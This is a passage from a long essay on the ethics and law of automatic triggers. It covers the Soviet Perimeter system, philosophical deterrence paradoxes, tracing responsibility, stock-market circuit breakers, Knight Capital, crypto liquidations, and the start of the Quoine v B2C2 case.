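In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a dead-man switch for its nuclear arsenal. If an American strike killed the leaders in Moscow before they could order a reply, the system, known as Perimeter, would send a launch order to the surviving missiles. Its nickname, Dead Hand, sometimes refers to the whole system and sometimes only to a fully automatic version that may never have gone into service. Nobody has used Perimeter in war, but it is still the best real example for a question philosophers were debating in the same years, which was whether someone may arm a device to do what it would be wrong to do by hand.

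### What had to happen before a launch

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) adds evidence from Soviet documents and memoirs. Together, the two accounts describe four steps.

1. The leadership sends a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to. It probably needed the agreement of the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Because it launches nothing, they did not have to be certain of an attack before sending it.
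2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. A reserve command post loses contact with the leadership and with the General Staff's central command post.
4. The reserve post issues a launch order. Command rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, radio the order directly to the nuclear missiles, so that local crews need do nothing.

The leaders are therefore the ones who set the device, and the preliminary command arms it. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, which left its silo in Kazakhstan and flew towards Kamchatka.

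### Who, or what, gave the last order

Witnesses disagree about the fourth step. Much of the testimony is in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis by a former US Army officer who interviewed retired Soviet officials after the Cold War.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, told Hines in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and overpressure would together set off the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, gave a similar account six months later. He said that someone at the centre would unblock the system and local sensors would then trigger the launch, by which time every decision-maker would presumably be dead.

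In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, who had designed the automatic trigger with his staff, said that it "was never realized". Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff also said that the idea was never put into practice, because it could start a war by accident.

Korobushin mentioned the Dead Hand while explaining why an American directive on nuclear targeting would have been futile, so he had a motive to make retaliation sound certain. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the failure of his own design. The documents also support Surikov's account. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary, but that the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way.

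So the fourth step probably involved people, though how much they could decide is unknown. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the Soviet command specialist Valery Yarynich saw in the early 1980s that a handful of duty officers in deeply buried concrete spheres might have had to make the decision. The Independent's review of David E Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, calls them "relatively junior". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes a single man with a launch button. People have the least to do in Blair's version, where a small team only carries out "certain mechanical procedures".

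That difference matters more than the number of officers. An officer ordered to turn a key whenever explosions coincide with a loss of communications is part of the sequence, but his orders leave him nothing to decide, although unlike a relay he could disobey. The United States relied on people more openly. Blair notes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it gave some commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost touch with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

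### Kahn's doomsday machine

The American strategist Herman Kahn had imagined a system with no such officer in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine is a device, buried thousands of feet down, whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device, and nobody can intervene.

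Kahn granted that the machine was frightening, certain to act and fairly cheap, which was most of what strategists claimed to want in a deterrent. He rejected it anyway, because a failure of deterrence "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Perimeter, on the evidence above, was much more cautious. It was normally off, its missiles were aimed at an attacker rather than at all of humanity, and somebody in a bunker probably had to act. But the leaders who armed it would still have been arranging the deaths of millions of civilians when killing them could no longer protect anyone.

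### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that such an arrangement might nevertheless be right. He considered a "Special Deterrent Situation," in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it comes, since bluffing is unlikely to work, perhaps because spies would find out. Second, that intention would very likely prevent the attack. Third, the threatened harm is very large, but roughly equal to or smaller than the harm of the attack. Fourth, if the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

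Forming the intention to retaliate can reduce expected deaths even when acting on it would only add to them. In an invented example, a country with no deterrent faces a 20% chance, over ten years, of an attack that would kill 100 million people. An armed retaliatory system cuts the chance to 1%, but if the attack still comes, the system kills another 100 million people and saves nobody. Expected deaths are 0.20 × 100 million = 20 million without the system and 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million with it.

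Kavka did not assume that people should always do whatever has the best expected result. He assumed it only where disaster is at stake, where people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and where the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even that limited assumption produces three paradoxes:

- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most people think the opposite, because a man who plans a murder and is forestalled by his victim's heart attack seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka's reply is that a deterrent intention is peculiar. It has effects of its own on other people, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never arises.
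- A rational and morally good person cannot form the intention. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she cannot sincerely plan to do it. A vengeful person can, which means that her virtue prevents her from doing the right thing.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, for example by a course of re-education that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. A leader who is already that vengeful may have a duty not to reform.

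In discussing the third paradox, Kavka says that a defender whose threats nobody believes can hand control of the retaliation to people known to be eager to punish, to machines programmed to retaliate, or to her own corrupted future self. With a machine, she need never corrupt herself into someone who would launch, because she has nothing left to do after arming it.

David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) likewise includes automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without intending to retaliate. That seems only half right, because a leader who arms an automatic system avoids having to decide later but still intends the missiles to fly if the attack comes, just as Davis Lu intended a lockout if his account was closed. Her whole act takes place when she arms the system, so any objection to the killing has to be weighed then.

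Other philosophers reject the split between intending and acting. Anthony Kenny held that the intention itself is wrong because the act would be. David Gauthier instead argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, calls an objection of Kenny's sort the most famous philosophical criticism of nuclear deterrence, because it condemns the policy even if the threat works as intended.

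### Devices that strike only the guilty

Kavka's case is hard partly because the victims of retaliation are innocent. Two later papers take that feature away.

Larry Alexander borrowed Kahn's term for *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), but his machine punishes crime. It identifies wrongdoers without error and kills them automatically, even for small offences, after everyone has had fair warning. Alexander compares it to dangerous barriers, such as a deep moat around a landowner's property. A trespasser who sees the moat, tries to swim across and drowns has suffered far more than trespassing deserves, but few people would say that the owner had wronged him. The machine puts a similar danger between the wrongdoer and every offence, and he can avoid it just as easily. Anyone who accepts the moat but rejects the machine has to explain the difference, and disproportion alone can't explain it, because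 drowning is also out of proportion to trespassing.

One possible explanation is that a moat keeps people out, while the machine kills them after the offence is over. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn argued that this difference in timing matters less than it seems.

1. People may protect themselves from wrongdoing by attaching a cost to it, as they do with a spiked fence.
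2. Sometimes they can arrange for the cost to fall only after the offence. Imagine devices that reliably detect offenders and then punish them, and that nobody can call off once they are running. Quinn called what these devices inflict "m-punishments", for mechanical.
3. Activating the devices is a form of self-protection. The people who do it hope that nobody will offend, and anyone who has had the warning can avoid the penalty.
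4. If people may protect themselves with a threat that machines carry out, they may do so with a threat that officials carry out.
5. The right to punish therefore comes from the right to threaten, although most philosophers had supposed that it was the other way round.

The fourth step is the most open to attack, because a jailer has to choose to hurt somebody when the crime can no longer be prevented, whereas a device carries out the punishment without anyone deciding to at the time. Anyone persuaded by Kavka will doubt that a right to set up a threat implies a right to carry it out.

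The case for an automatic device needs only the first three steps, and their weak point is the claim that deterrence counts as self-defence. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, distinguishes violence that stops an attack under way from violence that prevents attacks through intimidation. Most people accept the first kind in the right circumstances. A defender of Quinn has to show that the second is also self-defence, or close enough to it to share its justification.

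If Quinn is right, arming a device can be permissible even when inflicting the same harm by hand after the event would look pointless. This conflicts with the courts' usual refusal to let an owner do by device what he may not do in person. But Quinn's argument covers only devices that can distinguish the guilty from the innocent, inflict proportionate harm and give fair warning. It therefore excludes spring guns and nuclear missiles, which cannot make that distinction.

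### Error, innocent victims and the chance to relent

RAND, an American research organisation, treats Dead Hand falsely detecting an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Requiring both explosions and silence makes a false firing less likely, but the two signs are not independent, because a single accidental detonation in central Moscow could produce the flash, the radiation and the silence.

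Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A false firing by an armed Perimeter would not count as unauthorised, because the leaders would already have given permission. The best protection was to keep the system off outside crises, which Korobushin said was the practice. That confines the danger to crises, when people are also most likely to believe false alarms.

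In the invented example, arming the system saves 18 million lives on average. If a false firing killed 100 million people abroad and provoked a reply that killed 100 million at home, a 9% chance of a false firing over the ten years would cancel that benefit. By this calculation, arming the system is justified even with an 8% chance of killing 200 million people by mistake, which is a good reason to distrust calculations of this kind. Kavka's assumption probably would not justify taking that chance, because it allows only a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

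The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although retaliation kills children who had no part in the attack. McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) argues that virtually every realistic use of nuclear weapons would either fail to discriminate between legitimate targets and other people or do disproportionate harm. This applies even to a small strike on a military base, because the danger of escalation makes the threat of such a strike credible. A warning, which was important for Quinn's devices, does not help a child in the target city who cannot stop her government from attacking.

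Proportion alone rules out Kahn's machine. The world had about three billion people in 1960. If the machine cut the chance of attack to 1%, expected deaths would be 0.01 × 3 billion = 30 million, more than the 20 million with no deterrent.

A fully automatic device also removes any chance to relent. Kavka observes that we regard a person who intends a wrong and then changes his mind as having corrected a moral failing. A leader who has armed Kahn's machine cannot act on a change of mind once the bombs fall, and nobody else can stop the retaliation. Strategists see this as the machine's great advantage, since an enemy who expects second thoughts may risk an attack.

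Soviet leaders seem to have wanted the threat of full retaliation to deter an attack while remaining free to reconsider if one came. Danilevich told Hines that they had loudly promised full retaliation for even one American nuclear weapon, but that in reality "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". When Hines asked Kataev how the Politburo would have responded to two or three missiles hitting remote bases in Siberia, he paused for some time and said that he didn't know.

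They also kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich called this "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today, because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it. If so, Kavka's argument cannot justify arming it, since a secret threat prevents no attacks. Perimeter's defenders argue instead that leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to launch hurriedly on a radar warning. This benefit does not require the enemy to know about the system. It would also be a reason to keep an officer in the bunker, because leaders can wait as long as retaliation is reasonably likely, even if it is not certain.

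### Tracing blame back to the person who armed the device

If Perimeter ever launched as designed, the leaders who armed it would probably be dead, so anyone who blamed them for the launch would have to trace the blame back to the preliminary command. The difficulty is different when the person who set a device is alive but has forgotten it. Suppose a farmer wires a shotgun to his shed door before a holiday, comes home, forgets about it, and months later sends his nephew to fetch a spade from the shed. The farmer could easily have prevented the shooting, but he didn't remember that the gun was there.

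The best-known account of tracing is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, people are responsible for what they do if they act from a way of making decisions that is their own and that responds to reasons. A man so drunk that he hardly notices the road does not meet this test when he hits a pedestrian. Fischer and Ravizza still hold him responsible, because he met the test when he started drinking and could reasonably have been expected to know what drinking might lead to.

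It is easier to hold the dead leader responsible than the drunk driver. The driver is drunk when he steers into the pedestrian, and that looks like an excuse. The leader does not act again after giving her command, and the launch is a delayed result of what she did while in full control, like the arrival of a poisoned parcel after the sender has died. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility for such consequences separately, and ask, roughly, whether the outcome depended on how the person acted. If the missiles would have stayed in their silos without her command, her death does not change her responsibility.

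The farmer's case is more like the driver's. He is sober and reasonable when he sends his nephew to the shed, but he has forgotten the gun and doesn't know he is putting his nephew in danger. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he is responsible if he should have realised when he wired the gun that he might forget it.

Holly Smith examined this kind of ignorance in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her main example, a doctor damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, a danger he would have known about if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith called the earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person ignorant when the time comes to act. She asked whether the doctor is to blame only for not reading the journals or also for the injury. She thought the case for blaming him for the injury as well was weaker than it looks, because he was trying to help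 when he turned up the oxygen, and another doctor who neglected the same journals may never have treated such a baby.

The farmer's benighting act was to leave an armed gun behind an unlabeled door. If Smith's doubts are sound, the farmer deserves blame for that, not for sending the boy to the shed. The leader did not act in ignorance if she understood what she was arming. But if she never asked what else might set off the sensors, she is in the same position as the doctor.

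### Vargas's objection, and the replies to it

Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that tracing often leads back to someone who could not have foreseen the outcome. In his best-known example, Jeff decides as a teenager to become more of a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. He succeeds, and decades later, as a manager, he lays off his staff with needless cruelty. People blame Jeff for this, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen it. Vargas concluded that if tracing requires foresight, either we are responsible for much less than we think or our responsibility often rests on something else.

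This does little to excuse the leader. She sent the command so that missiles would launch if Moscow were destroyed, knowing she might be dead by then. It helps excuse her only if the system fires for a reason nobody had imagined.

The objection helps the farmer more. People do not choose to forget, and when he wired the gun he may have been sure that he never would. If he has since had a stroke, no choice of his explains his ignorance.

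Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas asks for too much detail. The young Jeff could not have foreseen those particular layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. This answer is convincing in the farmer's case. He knew that a gun on a door may shoot the wrong person, and forgetting about it is only one way that can happen. Even the stroke does not fully excuse him, because anybody who leaves a lethal device armed for months relies on staying alive, healthy and attentive throughout. For much the same reason, armies have to record where they lay mines.

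Matt King, in *Traction without Tracing* (2014), doubts that such cases need tracing at all. On his view, recklessness and negligence already explain them. The drunk driver took an unreasonable risk with other people's lives, and the harm he risked came about. The farmer did the same when he wired the gun, whatever his state of mind when he sent his nephew. The leader took her risk knowingly, so King would ask whether it was reasonable.

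In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argues that people can be to blame for a lapse even if it can't be traced to an earlier choice. In one of his cases, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, is caught up in a problem there and forgets the dog. She never decided to take a risk, but Sher thinks she can still be to blame because her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her and came from her own attitudes and habits of mind. On this view, a farmer who forgets the gun because he has never much cared about other people's safety is to blame for forgetting, whatever he could have foreseen. A farmer who forgets because of dementia is not to blame for forgetting, although he may still be to blame for setting the gun.

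### Whether it matters that the device fires

Suppose two leaders arm identical systems for identical reasons, but only one system fires, after a fault, and kills a million people. Michael Zimmerman, who denies that results add to blame, distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On this view, only the leader whose system fired is to blame for a million deaths, but both leaders deserve equally harsh judgement. This is supported by Kavka's example of a would-be murderer who doesn't kill because his intended victim has a heart attack first.

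The opposing view is that people must answer partly for what they actually bring about. Relatives of the dead would certainly not treat the two leaders alike. They may have good reasons, such as compensation, that are unrelated to how wicked either leader was. Zimmerman's position is stronger as an account of blame, because nothing either leader knew or chose explains the difference between them.

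Either way, tracing can justify blaming someone for a later harm only if they were to blame for the earlier act. If Kavka is right and arming the system was justified, the leader is responsible for the million deaths because she caused them knowingly and must answer for her reasons, but she may not deserve blame for them. The farmer has no such defence, because nothing in his shed was worth killing someone to protect.

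A decision to arm a device can also stop being justified later. A leader who arms Perimeter in a crisis has no reason to leave it armed when the crisis is over, and one who learns that a sensor is faulty has a reason to switch it off at once. The Soviet Union ended in 1991, but in 1993 Blair found Russia spending heavily to keep Perimeter on combat alert. The officials responsible had not designed the system, and the enemy it was built to deter was by then giving them aid. They could still have argued, as Kavka would for a country that already has a deterrent, that dismantling it unilaterally might invite the attack it was meant to prevent. Blair thought the greater danger was that it would go off by mistake.

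## Automatic trading halts: who bears the loss

Automatic trading halts provide real cases to study, unlike Perimeter, which has never launched anything in war. They stop trading in American shares dozens of times a day. Exchanges and regulators fix a limit in advance, and trading stops when prices reach it. This gives people time to find out what is happening before panic or a faulty program moves prices further. The harm is financial. Someone who needs to sell during a halt has to wait and may get a lower price.

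### How the American halts work

The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the rules for halting trading across the whole market. A halt depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Level if it closed at 6,000 | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes, if reached by 3.25 pm |
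| 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes, if reached by 3.25 pm |
| 20% | 4,800 | Rest of the day, whenever reached |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

Single stocks have a separate system called limit up-limit down (LULD). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved it in 2012 after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current price bands. For shares above $3, they are 5% either side of a recent average price for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. A pause in a large company's shares might go like this:

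1. The average price over the past five minutes is $25.00, so the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. Nobody may trade outside them.
2. Selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75. The best bid is $23.50, but it is outside the band, so no seller may accept it.
3. A 15-second limit state begins. If someone buys the shares on offer at $23.75, or the seller withdraws them, trading carries on. About eight in nine limit states in 2025 ended without a pause.
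4. Otherwise trading stops for five minutes. The stock's home exchange then collects orders and reopens it with an auction at a single price.

An investor with 1,000 shares might have gladly sold them at $23.50 if trading had not paused. If she sells in the reopening auction at $22.50, the pause has cost her $1,000, but if the price is $24.20, she is $700 better off. Whoever buys her shares has the opposite result. A pause therefore shifts money between traders, and when it begins, nobody knows who will gain.

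There were 10,763 pauses in 2025, 22.5% more than in 2024. The committee, whose members come from the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, saw no need to adjust the bands.

The exchanges scheduled their first overnight trading for late Sunday, 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The overnight rules, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), rely less on automatic action. If a stock closed at $25 and last traded at $24 before 7.45 pm, its lower band is $19.20, 20% below the lower price, and its upper band is $30, 20% above the higher price. Trading does not pause when the stock reaches a band. Someone at the home exchange must decide whether to halt trading, and a halt lasts until the overnight session ends.

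### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, after Asian stocks fell heavily, the American trading halts worked as written and made some prices worse. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). There were 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds (ETFs) whose shares trade like a company's. The other 80% of such products had no pauses.

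An ETF share is a claim on a basket of other shares. Trading firms normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they could not easily value the basket, because many of the shares in it had not started trading. By 9.35, five minutes after the opening, the NYSE had started trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The most popular index futures, which firms use to limit their risk, had hit their own 5% limit and stopped trading until 9.30. Nearly a fifth of ETFs fell by 20% or more, though most prices had recovered by midday.

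Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* indicates that the rules for reopening slowed that recovery. NYSE Arca, where many ETFs are listed, limited how far an auction price could be from the last price before the pause. If an auction could raise the price by at most 5%, for example, a fund worth $40 that paused at $30 would need six auctions to get back to $40. The pause was supposed to let buyers correct a mistaken price, but the limit stopped them from doing so all at once. ICI, the American fund industry's trade body, also blamed the lack of a common rule for reopening stocks. NYSE Arca's limits now widen if an auction cannot take place within them.

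Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the market opening. He had placed stop-loss orders to sell if prices fell 15%, but some sales went through at 30% down. A basic stop-loss order sells at whatever price is available once the stated level is reached, so Feight had set one of the pre-set triggers that hurt his clients. He could have named a minimum price, but then he might not have sold at all.

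The market-wide halt was not triggered because the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. It used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that had not yet opened. At current prices, the shares in the largest S&P 500 fund had fallen by 8%, enough to trigger a halt. Like the pedal at Waterfall, the index was a poor measure of what its users cared about. The missed halt may have done little harm, because the fund was back above its opening price by 9.40 and a 15-minute halt would have interrupted the recovery.

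### China's breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% fall in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both limits that afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. They said it had not caused the slump but conceded that it was doing more harm than good. In February the government replaced the chief securities regulator, Xiao Gang, who had also been in charge during the crash of 2015.

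*The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) describes a theoretical model by Subrahmanyam in which a circuit breaker can speed up a fall in prices. Traders who expect a halt sell early because they won't be able to sell during it, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A hypothetical investor must raise cash today. If she sells now, she gets 1% less than she hopes to get by waiting, but a halt before she sells would cost her 10%. Waiting makes sense while the chance of a halt is below 10%, because at that point the expected loss from a halt (0.10 × 10%) equals the 1% she gives up by selling now. As the index nears the threshold for a halt, the chance rises above 10%, and everyone in her position sells together. China's design made this worse because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points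 would end trading for the day.

The evidence from actual markets is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* found that on crash days, bids vanished and sell orders soared as shares approached their daily price limits. The paper attributes this to a magnet effect, but frightened investors might have behaved the same way without any limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) used intraday records and found that trading instead calmed down before shares hit their limits, especially when prices were falling. Both papers concern limits on single stocks, where people can still trade at the limit price if they find a partner. A circuit breaker that closes the whole market gives sellers more reason to hurry.

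*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, a simulation study from 2023, found price limits and circuit breakers about equally good at stopping falls when their settings matched. It also cites earlier work in which a breaker tied to an index made traders hurry to sell. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses, although three countries are too few to show that the breakers caused them. The American exchanges' own review of March 2020 concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

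Traders may get little warning before a halt. On 6 November 2026 South Korea's main index fell by more than 8% within three minutes of opening, after a slump in American technology shares, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also had to restrict automated selling, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). Bad overnight news can explain a fall that fast without any magnet effect.

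The case against China's regulators is stronger than the case against circuit breakers in general. They set the trigger for a day-long closure only slightly below the trigger for a short halt, although Subrahmanyam had published his model in 1994. But they removed the breaker after four trading days, as anyone who sets a trigger should do on learning that it is making things worse.

### Why investors cannot usually sue the exchange

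American stock exchanges are businesses, but the SEC also relies on them to police their members. When exchanges act as regulators, they have absolute immunity, so a claim for damages against them fails at the outset, however bad their alleged conduct.

In *City of Providence v. BATS*, the Second Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court in New York, listed six activities for which it had already granted immunity, including disciplining members and announcing the cancellation of trades. The immunity also covers failures to act. In an earlier case, investors had accused the NYSE of deliberately not stopping illegal trading by its member firms, and the court held that the exchange was immune.

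The City of Providence and other investors complained that seven exchanges had sold high-speed traders detailed data feeds, space for their computers next to the exchanges' own, and special order types. One type allegedly stayed hidden until a stock reached a certain price, then moved ahead of other orders. The court held that the exchanges were not immune, because they had sold these products while running their own markets, not while overseeing anyone. It sent the case back without deciding whether the allegations were true. Mealey's *Rehearing Denied, Panel's Absolute Immunity Ruling In Securities Suit Stands* (2018) reports that the court later refused to rehear the appeal.

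A pause under LULD is much closer to regulation than to a product for sale, since the exchanges are carrying out a plan that the SEC approved. The judges added in a footnote that, even without immunity, a court might refuse to hear a challenge to conduct that followed SEC-approved rules, because Congress meant the SEC to make those rules. They left that question open.

An investor has a better chance with a complaint about how an exchange runs its systems than with one about whether it halts trading. After Nasdaq's software failed during Facebook's stock-market debut in May 2012, a federal judge in New York held that Nasdaq was immune from claims over its decision not to halt trading, but not from claims over how it had designed, tested and promoted the software. By the same reasoning, an investor who lost money on 24 August 2015 would have a stronger claim over a badly run auction than over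 the trading pause before it.

Exchange rules also limit compensation. Nasdaq's rule at the time of the Facebook failure generally disclaimed liability but allowed payments to member firms when its systems failed to process an order correctly. The usual limit was $500,000 a month for all claims combined. The SEC allowed Nasdaq to pay up to $62 million over the Facebook failure, but one bank, UBS, put its own loss at more than $350 million. Such a rule does not cover losses from a trading pause that worked as written, because the system did not fail.

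Immunity has been "a sore point" for many traders since exchanges began turning into profit-making companies, according to Markets Media's *Appeal Court Dents SRO Immunity Claim* (2017). The objection is reasonable because a company that earns fees from trading has a financial interest in when trading stops, unlike a government regulator.

### Knight Capital and the duty to install a trigger

The SEC penalised the brokerage firm Knight Capital for having too few automatic controls. On 1 August 2012 Knight started using new software to send orders to exchanges, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers,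 which then also began sending orders without stopping.

Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, brokers that send orders directly to exchanges must have controls that block orders above pre-set financial limits and orders that look like mistakes. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

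The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight wanted or foresaw the faulty trades. Knight was at fault for trading without adequate controls, much as State Rail was at fault for relying on a pedal it had been told was defective. But State Rail's critics had to argue about what a careful operator would have done, whereas a published rule already specified the kind of control Knight had to install.

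Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, so most of the people who had traded with Knight kept their gains. Whether a firm can undo a bad trade made by its program depends partly on whose knowledge counts, which was the issue in *Quoine v B2C2*.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges use automatic triggers to close customers' positions. A trader with a $10,000 deposit might hold a position worth $100,000 in bitcoin. If bitcoin falls by nearly 10%, the deposit is almost gone, so the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position to avoid a loss that the trader cannot cover. Each forced sale pushes the price down a little and can trigger the next one, even if no trader chooses to sell.

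On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Within a day exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

Some exchanges also closed winning traders' positions. They do this when the losers' deposits and the exchange's reserve fund can't cover what the winners are owed. This can badly hurt a cautious investor. For example, a fund might own $1 million of tokens and bet the same amount on a fall, so that its gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet and the tokens then drop another 20%, the fund loses $200,000, although it was never close to running out of money.

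Binance, the largest crypto exchange, paid about $283 million to customers who had used any of three tokens as security for their positions. One of them, USDe, is designed to be worth a dollar but fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar on other markets. Because Binance valued the tokens at its own market's prices, it liquidated customers whose security was worth far more elsewhere. These liquidations were false triggers, and Binance paid the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight.

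Binance had announced a few days earlier that it would start valuing the other two tokens differently on 14 October. This could have been a routine improvement, but a claimant would surely ask whether Binance already knew the old method was unsafe.

Binance later offered another $400 million in vouchers and loans, including vouchers for customers who had lost a large share of their assets in liquidations, but said it did not accept liability for those losses. The first payment compensated customers for prices that had gone wrong on Binance's own market, while the second was a goodwill gesture to people who had lost money mostly because the market fell.

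Binance lacks the immunity of an American stock exchange, but its terms of use require disputes to go to private arbitration. This requirement may not always protect it. In 2024 the Court of Appeal for Ontario refused to enforce a Binance arbitration clause in a case about the sale of crypto derivatives to Canadians, partly because arbitration in Hong Kong would have cost a typical customer far more than the claim was worth.

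### Should exchanges have to pay?

Exchanges publish their thresholds, so investors can plan for halts by borrowing less or setting a minimum sale price. Notice counts for more here than it did in *Ilott v Wilkes*, because investors agree to trade under the rules and risk losing money rather than being shot. But investors who know each rule may not foresee how the rules will work together. Few who read them before 24 August 2015 could have foreseen that a pause and a limit on auction prices would hold a fund's price far below the value of the shares it held.

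The rules also apply the same price band to everyone, whether a pension fund or a retired teacher. Some people are still hurt more than others, because a person who must repay a loan that afternoon cannot wait for prices to recover. Exchanges can fairly answer a charge of favouritism by pointing to this equal treatment, but not when they sell some traders an advantage. In *City of Providence*, the court denied them immunity for such sales.

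The best argument for giving exchanges immunity is that halts benefit the public. An exchange would hesitate to call a halt if it had to pay for the resulting losses, and would call too many if it had to pay for failing to halt. But if the whole market benefits from halts, it is hard to see why the few people who lose money in them should bear the cost. A small charge on every trade could pay for a fund to compensate them.

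Losses would be hard to prove under such a fund. If trading had continued, the investor who wanted $23.50 for her shares might have received it, or her order might have been too late. The fund would also pay people whose price fell during a pause but collect nothing from those whose price rose. That is a good reason not to compensate people for ordinary pauses.

That reason is weaker when there is an independent measure of what the asset was worth. Binance could work out what it owed by comparing prices with a later market price. A similar calculation would have been possible for many of the ETFs that plunged on 24 August 2015, once the shares they held were trading. In such cases an exchange could pay for the error without paying for every fall in the market. Under American law, an exchange that followed its approved rules probably does not have to pay, although the SEC can make it change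 those rules.

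## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Binance compensated some customers after its automatic liquidations went wrong. After a similar failure in April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled the trades. B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that the trades were binding. Quoine's main defence depended on what B2C2 had known when it made the contracts, but two programs had made them around midnight, with nobody watching.

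### How ether came to sell at 250 times its price

Quoine ran the exchange and was also the biggest trader on it. Its Quoter Program read prices from other exchanges and placed standing offers to buy and sell based on them, so that customers always had someone to trade with. This is called market-making, and Quoine did about 98% of it on its platform. The failure then developed in five steps.

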